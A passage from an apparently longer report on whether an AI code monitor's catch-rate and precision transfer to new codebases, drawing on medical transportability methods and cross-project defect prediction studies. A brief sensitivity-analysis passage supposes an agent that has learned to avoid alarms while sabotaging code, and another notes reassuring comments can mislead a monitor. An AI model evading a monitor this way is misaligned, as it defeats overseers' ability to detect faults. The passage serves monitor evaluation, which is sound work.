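| | Catch-rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the source | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| True value in the target | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| Target estimate if precision carries over | 50.0% | 75.0% |
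| Target estimate if the catch-rate carries over | 40.0% | 84.8% |
| Target estimate if the odds of all three causes rise by the same factor | 46.5% | 82.9% |

None of the estimates is correct. The one that assumes a constant catch-rate is closest to the true value, but a different assumption could be closest with other invented numbers. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that no measure of accuracy depends on the marker alone. Precision carries over only if the required cause is equally common in both places. The catch-rate carries over only if the frequency of the alternative cause changes in proportion to the odds of having the marker, and there is usually no reason why it should.

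The case for a constant catch-rate is somewhat stronger for a code monitor than for a BRCA1 mutation. The mutation exists before the cancer and contributes to it, whereas the monitor raises an alarm in response to a fault already in the code. Faults can therefore become more frequent without changing how the monitor responds to each one, although the mix of faults may change at the same time.

### Weighting source cases by how typical they are of the target

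With more than a few features, many combinations have too few cases to fill in a table like the one above. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they know the ages and habits of a new population but not who fell ill. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe a weighting method that needs outcomes only from the source. Applied to a monitor's catch-rate, it has three steps:

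1. Pool the changes from both codebases and train a classifier to predict, from a change's features, which codebase it came from.
2. Weight each source change by the predicted probability that it came from the target, divided by the predicted probability that it came from the source.
3. Add up the weights of the bad source changes that the monitor caught, and divide by the total weight of all bad source changes.

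In the two-feature example, small tested changes get a weight of 0.2 because they are a fifth as common in the target as in the source. Large untested changes get a weight of 5, and the rest get 1. The 200 large untested bad changes in the source then count as 1,000, and the weighted catch-rate is again 58%.

The method assumes covariate shift and positivity, the condition from the causal theory that every combination of features in the target has some chance of occurring in the source. It can estimate a monitor's accuracy even if the monitor is poor.

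*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) points out two weaknesses of weighting. The weights are wrong if the classifier in the first step is wrong, and even if it is right, the estimate is less precise than the data allow. An alternative is to use the source cases to fit a model that predicts errors from features, then apply it to the target's features, but this fails if that model is wrong.

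Morrison and colleagues combine the weights and the error model in a "doubly robust" estimator. It starts with the error model's predictions for the target, then uses the weighted source cases to correct the average mistake in those predictions. With enough data, the result is correct if either the weights or the error model is correct. It can still be wrong if covariate shift does not hold, because both parts assume it.

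A company may be unwilling to share even the features of individual changes. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) adapts a method called entropy balancing to work from averages alone. Entropy balancing finds the most even set of weights that makes the source averages match the target's. In the two-feature example, the company would need to disclose only that 70% of its changes are large and 70% are in untested modules. The method would then recover the correct weights and the 58%.

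This works in the example because each feature multiplies the weight by five, so the weight for large untested changes can be calculated from the weights for the other kinds. The same two averages fit catch-rates from about 52% to 61%, depending on how often large changes are also untested. Sheng and colleagues also offer a version that allows more complicated patterns of weights, but the analyst has to specify the pattern. In the example, disclosing the share of changes that are both large and untested would show which catch-rate in that range is right.

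### A large correction in lung cancer screening

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends these methods to the catch-rate and to several sources at once. It uses outcomes from two large American screening trials to evaluate a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The target population was everyone in the United States who met one trial's entry criteria, represented by 219 people from a national health survey. This population was less healthy than the trial participants. For example, 20% had a history of diabetes, compared with about 9% in the trials.

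| | Pooled trials | Estimate for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-rate | 61% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 33% | 59% |
| Chance of ranking a random case above a random non-case | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The model ranks people about equally well in both populations. But at the same threshold, it flags many more people in the target population, both those who later develop cancer and those who don't. A code monitor could behave the same way in a codebase full of suspicious-looking changes. Its owners might welcome the higher catch-rate without realising that lowering the threshold in the source codebase would have had much the same effect.

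The weighting, error-model and doubly robust methods all give a target catch-rate of 83% or 84%. Their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on modelling choices. But all three methods assume covariate shift, so their agreement isn't evidence for it. The analysis couldn't test that assumption because it had no cancer outcomes from the survey.

### Cases the source never had

If the positivity condition fails, an error model will still extrapolate a figure for the missing kinds of change, so the problem can go unnoticed. In the lung study, Steingrimsson and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the target to people who could have entered the trial. A company can likewise apply the source result only to the part of its code that the source covers.

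To account for the remaining code, the company can calculate upper and lower limits on the overall catch-rate. Suppose 10% of the bad changes in the target are in a language that the source lacks, and the estimated catch-rate for the rest is 70%. The overall catch-rate is then between 63%, if the monitor misses everything in the new language, and 73%, if it catches everything. Using several sources makes the problem less common, because each kind of change then needs to occur in at least one source, not in every source.

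Kinds that are merely rare in the source cause a related problem. If 95 of 100 bad source changes have a weight of 0.5 and the other five have a weight of 10, those five account for more than half of the total weight. The 100 cases are then about as informative as 18 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares).

### How wrong the assumption would have to be

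Testing the covariate-shift assumption requires labels from the target codebase. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) suggests calculating how the result changes as departures from the assumption grow. Its method multiplies the odds of the outcome in the target by e^η for every combination of features. Covariate shift corresponds to η = 0, which leaves the odds unchanged. The 2024 lung-screening paper gives the equivalent formula for the catch-rate.

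Suppose a monitor raises 500 alarms on 10,000 changes in the target codebase. In the source codebase, 60% of alarms were correct, and 1% of the changes without an alarm were bad. If covariate shift holds with the alarm as the only feature, the same rates apply in the target, so the monitor caught 300 bad changes there and missed 95.

| Odds of being bad, relative to the source | Caught | Missed | Catch-rate | Share of all changes that are bad |
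|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 214 | 48 | 82% | 2.6% |
| The same (covariate shift) | 300 | 95 | 76% | 4.0% |
| Twice as high | 375 | 188 | 67% | 5.6% |

The data can't determine the factor, but outside knowledge of how common bad changes are can narrow it down. If past incidents suggest that between 4% and 5.6% of changes are bad, the company can consider only factors between one and two and report a catch-rate of 67% to 76%.

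This range still assumes that the odds shift by the same factor for code changes with and without an alarm. If the odds doubled only for changes without an alarm, the catch-rate would be 61%. An agent that has learned to avoid alarms would cause this kind of difference, so a company worried about deliberate sabotage should vary the two factors separately.

### Bounds on the error in an unseen codebase

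A more general approach is to find the worst possible result across all targets compatible with the source data and a selection diagram. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a quantity partially transportable if the data and the diagram together imply an upper limit on its value in the target.

In one of their examples, classifiers predict a yes-or-no label from ten yes-or-no causes and two other variables, W and Z. The label is "yes" when an odd number of the causes are present, except that a hidden disturbance reverses it in 20% of cases. W shows whether the disturbance occurred, with an error rate of 1% or 2% in the two sources, but in the target it is no better than a coin toss. Z copies the label 90% of the time and copies W the other 10%.

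| Information the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses W is the most accurate in both sources but useless in the target. Its worst-case error rate, across all targets compatible with the sources and the diagram, is about 90%. More data from the same sources wouldn't lower this bound, because the sources don't show how W behaves elsewhere. A code monitor would have the same problem if it relied on developers marking risky changes in the description and the target's developers didn't do this.

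A classifier that used only the direct causes of the label would be safe here but inaccurate. Z is an effect of the label, but it predicts the label nearly as well in the target as in the sources because the mechanism that produces Z is the same everywhere. The classifier that uses Z has a worst-case error of about 5%.

Jalaldoust and colleagues search possible causal models for a worst case. Each candidate must reproduce the source data and use the same mechanism in source and target for any variable that has no arrow from S. They keep the candidate with the highest error in the target. For problems with many variables, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks.

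Jalaldoust and colleagues also tried the method on images of coloured digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was five or higher. Colour matched the correct answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed any relationship between colour and answer in the target. A classifier with ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two standard methods for making classifiers more robust gave 90% and 65%, both worse than guessing. A classifier trained on grey images had a worst-case error of 25%, and so did one trained against the worst cases that the researchers' search found. The training of that last classifier used the diagram, which gave it an advantage over the standard methods.

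These experiments use about a dozen simulated variables or small images, which are much simpler than the text a code monitor reads. The bounds also depend on whether it is correct to leave certain arrows out of the diagram. If a company can't justify leaving out the arrow from S to Alarm, the upper limit on the share of faults missed may be close to 100%.

### Combining a few labels with many machine judgements

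Labels from the target remove the need for covariate shift. But expert labels are expensive, while a second AI model can judge every change cheaply, though with some errors. Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine the two. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend it to catch-rates and false-alarm rates:

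combined estimate = expert estimate + ω × (judge's estimate on all changes − judge's estimate on the labelled changes)

For example, suppose experts label 400 randomly chosen changes out of 10,000 and find 40 bad ones, of which the monitor caught 26. The expert estimate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If we treat the judge's verdicts as correct, the monitor's catch-rate is 70% on the same 400 changes and 76% on all 10,000. The difference suggests that the 400 happened to contain faults that were harder to catch than usual. The combined estimate is 71% with ω = 1 and 68% with ω = 0.5.

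If the judge is too lenient or too strict, the bias affects both of its estimates and cancels out in large samples. The analyst calculates ω from the data to make the combined estimate as precise as possible, and ω is near zero when the judge is uninformative. With enough labels, the combined estimate is therefore at least as precise as the expert estimate alone.

Zou and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 labelled cases and several judges, ranging from a perfect model of the outcome to random numbers. The estimates were more precise with better judges and with more unlabelled cases. Even random numbers improved the catch-rate estimate slightly, because the unlabelled cases still help measure how often the score exceeds the threshold overall. The score under evaluation can also serve as the judge, so a company could use the monitor's own suspicion scores.

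The main obstacle for code monitors is that bad changes are rare. In the payment system described earlier, 20 of 10,000 changes were bad, so a random sample of 400 labeled changes would include about one bad change. No judge can make up for having so few bad changes, and the guarantee about precision applies only to large samples.

A company can find more bad changes by labelling suspicious ones more often. Zou and colleagues allow this if every change has some chance of being labelled and the analyst weights each label by the inverse of that chance. For instance, experts could label every change the monitor flagged and a random 5% of the rest, then count each change in that 5% sample 20 times.

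The method can also combine expert labels from a source codebase with machine judgements in the target, but this again requires the covariate shift assumption.

### From several codebases to the next one

A developer that has tested a monitor in several codebases can measure directly how much the catch-rate varies between them. Suppose the rates in six codebases are 92%, 88%, 85%, 80%, 74% and 61%. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is 11.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 68% to 92%, ignoring sampling error within each codebase.

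That interval describes the average over all codebases of this kind. A company wants to know the rate in its own codebase, for which it needs a prediction interval. With m for the average, s for the standard deviation and N for the number of codebases, the two intervals are:

confidence interval = m ± t × s/√N

prediction interval = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/N)

With t = 2.57, the value for six observations, the prediction interval runs from 49% to 111%. Since no catch-rate can exceed 100%, statisticians usually do this calculation with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share caught to the share missed. Converted back to percentages, the prediction interval is then 39% to 97%.

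Testing more codebases would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 50 codebases and the same average and spread in log-odds, the confidence interval would be 79% to 85%, but the prediction interval would still be 52% to 95% because the catch-rate itself varies between codebases.

Some of the observed spread is due to chance. If each of the six rates came from 50 faults, sampling error would account for about a quarter of the variance between them. A random-effects meta-analysis separates this error from the real differences.

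The prediction interval also assumes that the next codebase is a random draw from the same population as the others. Results from six popular open-source projects don't support a prediction for a private banking system, because Yang and colleagues found lower catch-rates in proprietary repositories.

If the company knows the features of its own code, it can first reweight the results from each source codebase to match those features. If covariate shift holds for all six, the reweighted rates should agree apart from sampling error. If they still range from 61% to 92%, the assumption is false for at least one codebase, although the data don't show which. Agreement would support the assumption but not prove it, because all six could differ from the company's codebase in the same way.

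### How often medical models perform well in a new population

In *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, Snell, Hua and colleagues (2015) used prediction intervals to estimate how likely a medical model is to perform well in a new population. They left out each study in turn, developed the model on the others, and tested it on the one left out.

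The model's performance counted as good if it ranked a random pair of patients correctly at least 70% of the time and had a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope is 1 when predicted risks vary as much as they should.

One model predicted deaths from breast cancer, using 7,435 patients from eight countries. It was tested with and without recalibration, which here meant re-estimating the baseline risk from the new country's data. The average slope was almost perfect either way, at 0.99 without recalibration and 1.00 with it, but recalibration narrowed the prediction interval for a new country from 0.41–1.58 to 0.93–1.08. It also raised the probability of good performance from 0.22 to 0.67. Using the nearest country's baseline risk instead gave a probability of only 0.15.

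The other model diagnosed deep vein thrombosis and used data from 10,002 patients in 12 studies. Even with recalibration, its probability of good performance was only about 0.03 (the abstract gives 0.02). Recalibration made the overall number of predicted cases more reliable. In a new population, that number would probably be 5% to 14% too high with recalibration, but anywhere from 59% too low to 154% too high with an average baseline risk. However, the model ranked only 69% of pairs correctly on average, and its slope varied widely between studies. Lowering the ranking requirement from 70% to 65% raised the probability to 0.43, so the low figure is partly due to the limit Snell and colleagues chose.

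All these probabilities come from a statistical model fitted to eight or twelve studies. The model assumes that performance is normally distributed across populations, which can hardly be confirmed from so few studies. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the best scale for such calculations needs more research. In the six-codebase example, switching to the log-odds scale lowered the bottom of the interval from 49% to 39%. Snell and colleagues' formula uses a slightly larger t-value, which would lower it further, to 35%.

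They also looked for the cause of the breast cancer model's inconsistency. One country had an unusual pattern of risk over time, and leaving it out raised the probability of good performance without recalibration from 0.22 to 0.32. Similarly, a monitor's developer who attributes the 61% catch-rate to something unusual about that codebase would need to test the explanation on new codebases, because with only six codebases it is easy to find some feature that sets the worst one apart.

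For a code monitor, the closest equivalent of recalibration is adjusting the alarm threshold in the target codebase. This can take little work because almost all changes are harmless in most codebases. The share of changes that raise an alarm is therefore close to the false-alarm rate, and a company can set the threshold to keep that rate at a chosen level. The adjustment could correct a shift like the one in the lung study, where the model ranked people equally well in both populations but flagged many more in one of them. It wouldn't help a monitor that, like the thrombosis model, is poor at telling bad cases from harmless ones.

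## How often defect predictors worked on other projects

Since 2002, software engineers have tested whether a defect predictor trained on one software project works on another. A defect predictor is a statistical model that estimates which files or components contain bugs, so that a team with limited time can inspect those first.

A defect predictor uses a few numbers about a file to estimate the probability that the file is defective. Unlike a code reviewer, it doesn't look for a particular fault. Some of the numbers describe the code, such as its length and its complexity (roughly, how many different paths execution can take). Others describe the file's history, such as how many developers have edited it, how many bugs it had before, and its churn, which is the amount of code added, deleted or modified. The predictor's developers fit it to past releases whose defective files they already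 know. It typically labels a file defective if the probability is above 50%.

Defect predictors work fairly well within a single project. Zimmermann's talk *Cross-project defect prediction* lists six predictors from an earlier study, each using a different kind of data. Their precision ranged from 74% to 86% and their catch-rates from 54% to 84%. But a new project has no bug history to learn from, and an older one may have kept poor records. Cross-project defect prediction instead trains a model on one project's history and uses it to look for defect-prone code in another.

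### 622 attempts between 12 systems

Thomas Zimmermann, Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues reported a large early test in *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009). They collected 28 datasets from 12 systems: eight from Microsoft, including Internet Explorer and the Windows kernel, and the open-source projects Firefox, Eclipse, Derby and Tomcat. Some datasets covered different versions of one system, and some described whole components instead of files. The predictors used six measures: lines added, deleted and modified as shares of the total, average churn per commit, and complexity and pre-release bugs per line.

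The researchers trained a model on each dataset and tested it on datasets from other systems. After excluding models that gave every file the same answer, they had 622 results. A result counted as a success if its precision, catch-rate and accuracy (the share of all files with the correct label) were all above 75%. Only 21, or 3.4%, succeeded. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (Herbold, 2017) gives the average precision as 37%.

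Success could depend on the direction of the transfer. A model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective components in Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. A model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective components in Firefox, with a precision of 54%. Both browsers are written in C and C++, but they differ in many other ways, including whether their source is open and how widely their developers are spread. Zimmermann does not identify the cause and suggests testing whether other measures would help.

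The Internet Explorer model may have ranked Firefox's components reasonably well despite its low catch-rate. For every 100 defective components, it flagged only about seven in total, four of them correctly. If it ranked the components reasonably well but gave nearly all of them probabilities below 50%, a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed defects. If the ranking was poor, no threshold would have helped.

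Zimmermann and colleagues then ran 375 statistical tests to find which project traits affected the results, correcting for the number of tests. The table below gives some of their findings. A dash means no significant effect.

| Trait of the pair | Precision | Catch-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain, such as two browsers | – | – | Higher |
| Same programming languages | – | Lower | Higher |
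| Both from Microsoft | Higher | – | Lower |
| One open-source, one closed | – | Higher | Lower |
| Both use code review | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Target has more pre-release bugs per line | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Similarity between projects was therefore a poor guide. Catch-rates were even lower when projects shared a programming language. In every comparison where catch-rate and accuracy both changed, they changed in opposite directions. This may be because many traits mainly affect how many files the model flags. If most files are clean, flagging more files catches more defects but also mislabels more clean files, just as lowering the threshold would.

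The traits are also hard to separate with only 12 systems. All eight closed-source systems came from Microsoft, so we can't tell whether an effect comes from the company or from being closed source. Zimmermann and colleagues built decision trees that combine several traits to help engineers choose a source project. In the best group that Herbold reports, 32% of predictions succeeded. In this group, the target had more pre-release bugs and more varied complexity than the source, and the two systems ran either on different operating systems or both on Windows. The researchers found this group by searching the same 622 results, so its success rate would probably be lower for new pairs.

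### Whether 75% was the right standard

The 3.4% success rate on other projects looks less bad when predictors used within their own project are held to the same standard. Of the six that Zimmermann lists, only two had both precision and catch-rate above 75%.

The standard is also much harder to meet where defects are rare. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of defective files. If 40% of all files are defective, it reaches 75% precision with a false-alarm rate of about 18%. If only 5% are defective, it needs a false-alarm rate of 1.4% for the same precision.

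Most transfers failed even under a looser standard. He and colleagues (2012), whose results Herbold summarises, required a catch-rate above 70% but a precision of only 50%. They took 34 software releases as targets and tried every combination of one, two or three releases from other projects as the source. Only 2.5% of the combinations succeeded. At least one source worked for 18 of the 34 targets, but a team without labelled defects would have had to guess which one. Predictors trained within the same release did poorly too, with an average catch-rate of 49% and precision of 56%.

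Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012) objected to the choice of measure. A team rarely inspects every file that a predictor flags, and wants to find as many defects as possible in the time it has. Rahman and colleagues therefore assumed that inspectors read files in order of predicted risk, and plotted the share of defects found against the share of lines read. The area under this curve is their measure of cost-effectiveness. A predictor scores better if it puts a defective file of 100 lines first than if it puts one of 2,000 lines first, because the shorter file takes a twentieth of the reading.

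This measure depends only on the order of the files, not on the threshold. If the Internet Explorer model had ranked Firefox's components in a useful order but given them all low probabilities, it would have failed the 2009 test but done well on this measure.

Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu compared cross-project and within-project defect prediction on 38 releases of nine Apache Software Foundation projects. Herbold reports that the cross-project predictors did worse on the usual measures but were not significantly different in cost-effectiveness. They also performed well above random, according to *An Empirical Study on Software Defect Prediction with a Simplified Metric Set* (2014). This result supports the claim that a predictor can still be useful on another project. It doesn't show that any particular catch-rate carries over, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the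 two kinds of predictor were equally good.

Two of the same researchers did find a loss in a larger study of 85 releases from 12 Apache projects. *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2013) measured cost-effectiveness over the first 10% and 20% of lines read. Cross-project predictors were significantly worse than within-project ones at both cutoffs, whether they used measures of the code or of its history, and those that used the code lost more. Even within a project, predictors that used only measures of the code did little better than random over the first 20% of lines, so a cross-project predictor that matched one of them would still not be doing well.

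Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, tested 26 published approaches on 67 software releases. One measure, on which lower scores are better, weighted a missed defect 15 times as heavily as a false alarm. On the larger of two datasets, labelling every file defective scored 0.53 on this measure, while the approaches averaged 4.10. Reading the shortest files first, without any prediction, found about a third of the defects after 20% of the code had been read, and hardly any approach did better.

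Whether labelling every file defective saves money depends on the costs of errors and the share of files that are defective. If a miss costs 15 times as much as a false alarm, flagging a file saves money on average when its chance of being defective is above 1 in 16, or about 6%. In Herbold's datasets, 34% and 17% of the files were defective, so a predictor could improve on flagging everything only by recognising files whose chance was below that threshold. In the payment system described earlier, only 20 of 10,000 changes were bad. At the same cost ratio, flagging every change there would cost about 33 times as much as flagging none. It would be the less expensive choice only if a miss cost far more than 15 false alarms.

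Herbold also ranked the approaches by cost and by the usual accuracy measures, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.05). A buyer who compares monitors by accuracy could likewise choose one that is expensive to use, even if the accuracy ranking holds in their codebase.

### Results across 30 studies

Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction*, reviewed research published up to 2015. From 1,889 search results, they identified 46 relevant studies, 30 of which met their quality standards and reported usable data. For the meta-analysis, they used only studies that tested both cross-project and within-project predictors. They pooled the differences between the two in precision, catch-rate, ranking ability and F-measure, which combines precision and catch-rate in a single score. They also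 grouped the results by study, dataset and learning method to see where the differences came from.

Cross-project predictors tended to have higher catch-rates than within-project ones but lower precision. In a study by Turhan and colleagues (2009), which Herbold describes, the median catch-rate on data from NASA software rose from 75% within projects to 97% across projects, but the false-alarm rate rose from 29% to 64%. In a later experiment, a model trained on NASA data caught every defective module at a Turkish software company, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 98% of the clean modules.

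Moving a predictor to another project can raise or lower its catch-rate without much change in its ability to tell defective files from clean ones. In these studies the catch-rate rose, which on its own would suggest that the predictor had improved. The Internet Explorer model erred in the opposite direction and flagged almost nothing in Firefox.

Hosseini and colleagues found that catch-rate varied with the measures used to describe the code, while precision did not. Models based on decision trees or on similar past cases tended to do well, and the popular naive Bayes method was about average. Methods that adjust the source data to suit the target generally raised the catch-rate but had no clear effect on precision. The review also found that cross-project predictors beat within-project ones more often on the NASA data and a widely used collection of Java projects than on other collections.

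These links are only suggestive because most of the comparisons consider one factor at a time, so a learning method can look good just because researchers tested it on easy projects. The review concludes that cross-project prediction needed more research before anyone could rely on it, but it also cites practical successes. In one case, predictors trained on data from very different industries cut inspection effort by 72%.

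### Predicting which changes are risky

Predictors that assess one change at a time are more like a code monitor than predictors that assess whole files. Their warnings are also easier to act on, because a change has one author, who still remembers the details. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* notes that up to 155 developers had edited some files in the Mozilla project, so it can be unclear who should respond to a warning about a file.

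*Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues) tested such predictors on about 352,000 changes from 11 open-source projects. The models used eight measures of each change, including the number of files it touched, the lines it added and deleted, and whether it was meant to fix a bug. They left out measures of developer experience and file history, which a new project would not have.

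The researchers labeled the changes with an algorithm that starts from bug fixes and traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. It labeled 5% of changes in Mozilla as introducing a defect, compared with 44% in Rhino, a JavaScript engine. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the projects find and record bugs, because the algorithm can't trace a bug that nobody has fixed.

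Defect predictors trained on one project rarely did well on others. How well a model performed within its own project didn't indicate how well it would perform elsewhere, which is a reason not to choose a predictor by its results in a single source project.

Training on the project most similar to the target helped somewhat. For 6 of the 11 targets, the resulting model was among the best three of the ten available. A random choice would achieve this for about three targets on average, and for six or more about 8% of the time if the targets were independent. Models trained on the most similar project still tended to do worse than a model trained on the target itself.

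Models that used data from several projects did much better. Kamei and colleagues either pooled the data from the other projects or combined the predictions of separate models, and both approaches tended to perform as well as models trained on the target project itself. Removing data from dissimilar projects rarely helped, which suggests that variety in the training data mattered more than similarity to the target, at least among established open-source projects.

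### How closely a monitor resembles a defect predictor

The 3.4% in the 2009 study is the share of cases in which a predictor did well on a new project. Zimmermann and colleagues did not ask whether it did as well there as on the project it had learned from, so the figure doesn't show how often a measured catch-rate held. Kamei and colleagues did make that comparison, but across models that had each learned from a different project. A company that adopts a general monitor instead needs to know how much that one monitor's catch-rate varies between projects.

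A predictor trained on one project can fail on another because it has learned a rule that holds only in the first. It might learn from Internet Explorer, for example, that heavily edited components have more bugs, and then fail in a project where frequent editing is a sign of careful maintenance. An AI monitor can avoid this problem if its language model wasn't trained on the source codebase. The problem returns if developers train the monitor on labelled cases from that codebase, and it may return in a milder form if they adjust the monitor's instructions until it scores well there.

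A monitor also has much better evidence than most defect predictors. Rahman and Devanbu give the example of a developer who replaces a safe command for copying text with one that doesn't limit the length. This can create a serious bug without changing the usual measures of size and complexity, but a monitor that reads the code can detect the fault itself. Most defect predictors instead detect conditions in which a problem is likely, like the BRCA1 mutation in the earlier medical example. The link between those conditions and actual bugs can easily vary from one project to another.

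Differences in the share of bad cases affect both kinds of system. With a catch-rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, precision would be 73% if bad changes were as common as in Rhino and 16% if they were as rare as in Mozilla. A fixed threshold can also cause problems for both, as in the lung cancer study.

Rahman and Devanbu found that predictors based on measures of the code were fairly good at finding files that had been defective in the previous release, but worse at finding newly defective ones. Such a predictor would catch a smaller share of defects in a project where most defects are in newly defective files, just as a monitor catches a smaller share of faults where more of them are hard to see.

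Poor labels distort the measured catch-rate of both code monitors and defect predictors, but they harm predictors more because predictors also learn from them. Testers can largely avoid the problem for a monitor by planting faults. They have no such remedy for a predictor's training data if the only record of past bugs is incomplete.

The record of defect predictors is therefore strong evidence against assuming that precision or the number of alarms will stay the same in a new codebase. It is weaker evidence about the catch-rate of a monitor that never trained on the source project. But a monitor can also fail in ways that a defect predictor can't, because a reassuring comment or an unfamiliar in-house library can mislead a language model but not a model that only counts lines and edits.

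## Methods meant to make defect predictors transfer, and how they fared in replication

A predictor that only counts lines and edits works on a new project only if those counts mean the same thing there, and often they don't. Zhang (2016) found that the distributions of common code measures varied between projects that differed in traits such as programming language and system size. Starting in 2008, researchers proposed dozens of corrections for such differences, most of which use the target project's files but not its defect labels.

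### Rescaling the measurements

Watanabe and colleagues (2008) wanted to reuse a predictor across programming languages. Their method multiplies each measurement in the target by the source's average for that measure and divides it by the target's average. If the target's files are on average twice as complex as the source's, this halves every complexity value in the target.

Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu (2009) use logarithms and medians instead. For a file with measurement x, the formula is:

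new value = log(1 + x) − median of log(1 + x) in the file's own project + median of log(1 + x) in the reference project

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so the formula divides 1 + x by the project's typical value and multiplies the result by the reference project's typical value.

Suppose a source project has five files with complexities of 4, 9, 19, 39 and 79, and the last two are defective. A predictor trained on them might flag any file above 30. The target project's language needs more branches for the same work, so its median complexity is 99 instead of 19. Adding one to each complexity makes the medians 100 and 20, so rescaling divides the target's values by five.

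| Target file | Defective | Complexity | Flagged | Rescaled complexity | Flagged after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 14 | No | 2 | No |
| B | No | 59 | Yes | 11 | No |
| C | No | 99 | Yes | 19 | No |
| D | Yes | 179 | Yes | 35 | Yes |
| E | Yes | 349 | Yes | 69 | Yes |

On the raw numbers, the threshold of 30 catches both defective files but also flags two of the three clean ones. After rescaling, it flags both defective files and none of the clean ones. A predictor trained on the second project could err the other way, since it might use a threshold of 150, which would flag nothing in the first.

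Watanabe's averages would work here too, but one extreme file can distort them. If file E were generated code with a complexity of 10,000, the target's average would rise from 140 to 2,070, while its median would not change. Rescaling by averages would then reduce file D from 179 to about 3, and the predictor would miss it.

Both methods assume that the projects' measurements differ for reasons unrelated to defects. Suppose the target's files are more complex because the work is harder, and files B and C are defective too. The raw threshold would then catch all four defective files without a false alarm, while the rescaled one would miss two. The complexity values are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether to rescale. The same problem arose with the effort estimates in the causal theory, where the right correction depended on why they were higher.

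### Choosing which code to learn from

Turhan and colleagues (2009) take logarithms of the measurements but otherwise leave them unchanged, and discard source files that don't resemble the target. For each target file, their filter selects the ten source files with the closest measurements, and they train the predictor only on the selected files. For a target with 500 files, the filter would select at most 5,000 source files, and usually far fewer because many target files share neighbours.

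In the NASA tests described earlier, the filter lowered both the very high catch-rate and the high false-alarm rate of cross-project predictors. The filtered predictors came close to matching those trained on a company's own data. Turhan and colleagues therefore recommended the filter as a stopgap until a company has collected its own defect reports.

The filter assumes covariate shift, like the weighting methods described earlier, but it is cruder because it counts each source file either fully or not at all. The assumption can fail badly. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) reports that a study of automotive software found that the defective files in the source and target did not fall in the same range of measurements. The nearest source files then give the wrong answer, however close they are.

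Other methods choose whole projects. Zhimin He and colleagues (2013) train a classifier to tell each source project's files from the target's, and keep the projects for which it is least accurate. They also remove the measures that were most useful for telling the projects apart.

Krishna and Menzies looked instead for a "bellwether", a single project whose data can train a good defect predictor for the others in its group. Their method trains a predictor on each project, tests it on all the others, and picks the project whose predictor has the best typical result. A team then uses that project's data to predict defects in new projects until the predictions start to fail. Krishna and Menzies found bellwethers in the groups they examined and proposed the method as a simple baseline for more complicated ones.

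Choosing a source by its results on other projects makes more sense than choosing it by its results on its own data, which Kamei and colleagues found to be a poor guide. But this requires labelled defects from many projects and assumes that the new project belongs to the same group. The best of 20 candidates will also owe some of its results to chance, so it will probably do worse on new projects than it did when it was selected.

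### Finding features that two projects share

Transfer component analysis, the basis of a method called TCA+, combines measures instead of only rescaling each one separately. It searches for combinations whose distributions are similar in the source and target files, while keeping as much of the variation between files as possible. A predictor then learns from these combinations. Nam and colleagues (2013) found that the result depended heavily on how they had scaled the measures beforehand, so TCA+ first compares the two projects to select one of five scaling options, including no scaling.

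In a test on eight open-source projects, TCA+ improved predictions across projects. But it doesn't use defect labels when it makes the two projects' data more alike. If the target project has both more complex code and more defects, TCA+, like rescaling, can remove the difference in complexity that would have helped predict the extra defects.

All these methods require both projects to record the same measures. Heterogeneous defect prediction (Nam and Kim, 2015) drops this requirement. It scores how similar each source measure's distribution is to each target measure's and discards pairs below a cutoff. From the remaining pairs, it picks the set with the highest total similarity in which no measure appears twice. The predictor trains on the source measures in these pairs, then predicts defects from the matching target measures.

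For example, a source measure called "statements" and a target measure called "executable lines" might both fall mostly between 20 and 400, so the method would pair them. But the number of comments could have the same distribution but a quite different relationship to defects. File size in lines and file size in bytes measure nearly the same thing, but their distributions don't match unless someone rescales them first. In Nam and Kim's own test, most predictions were at least comparable to those from predictors trained on data from the target project itself.

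### Twenty-four approaches under the same conditions

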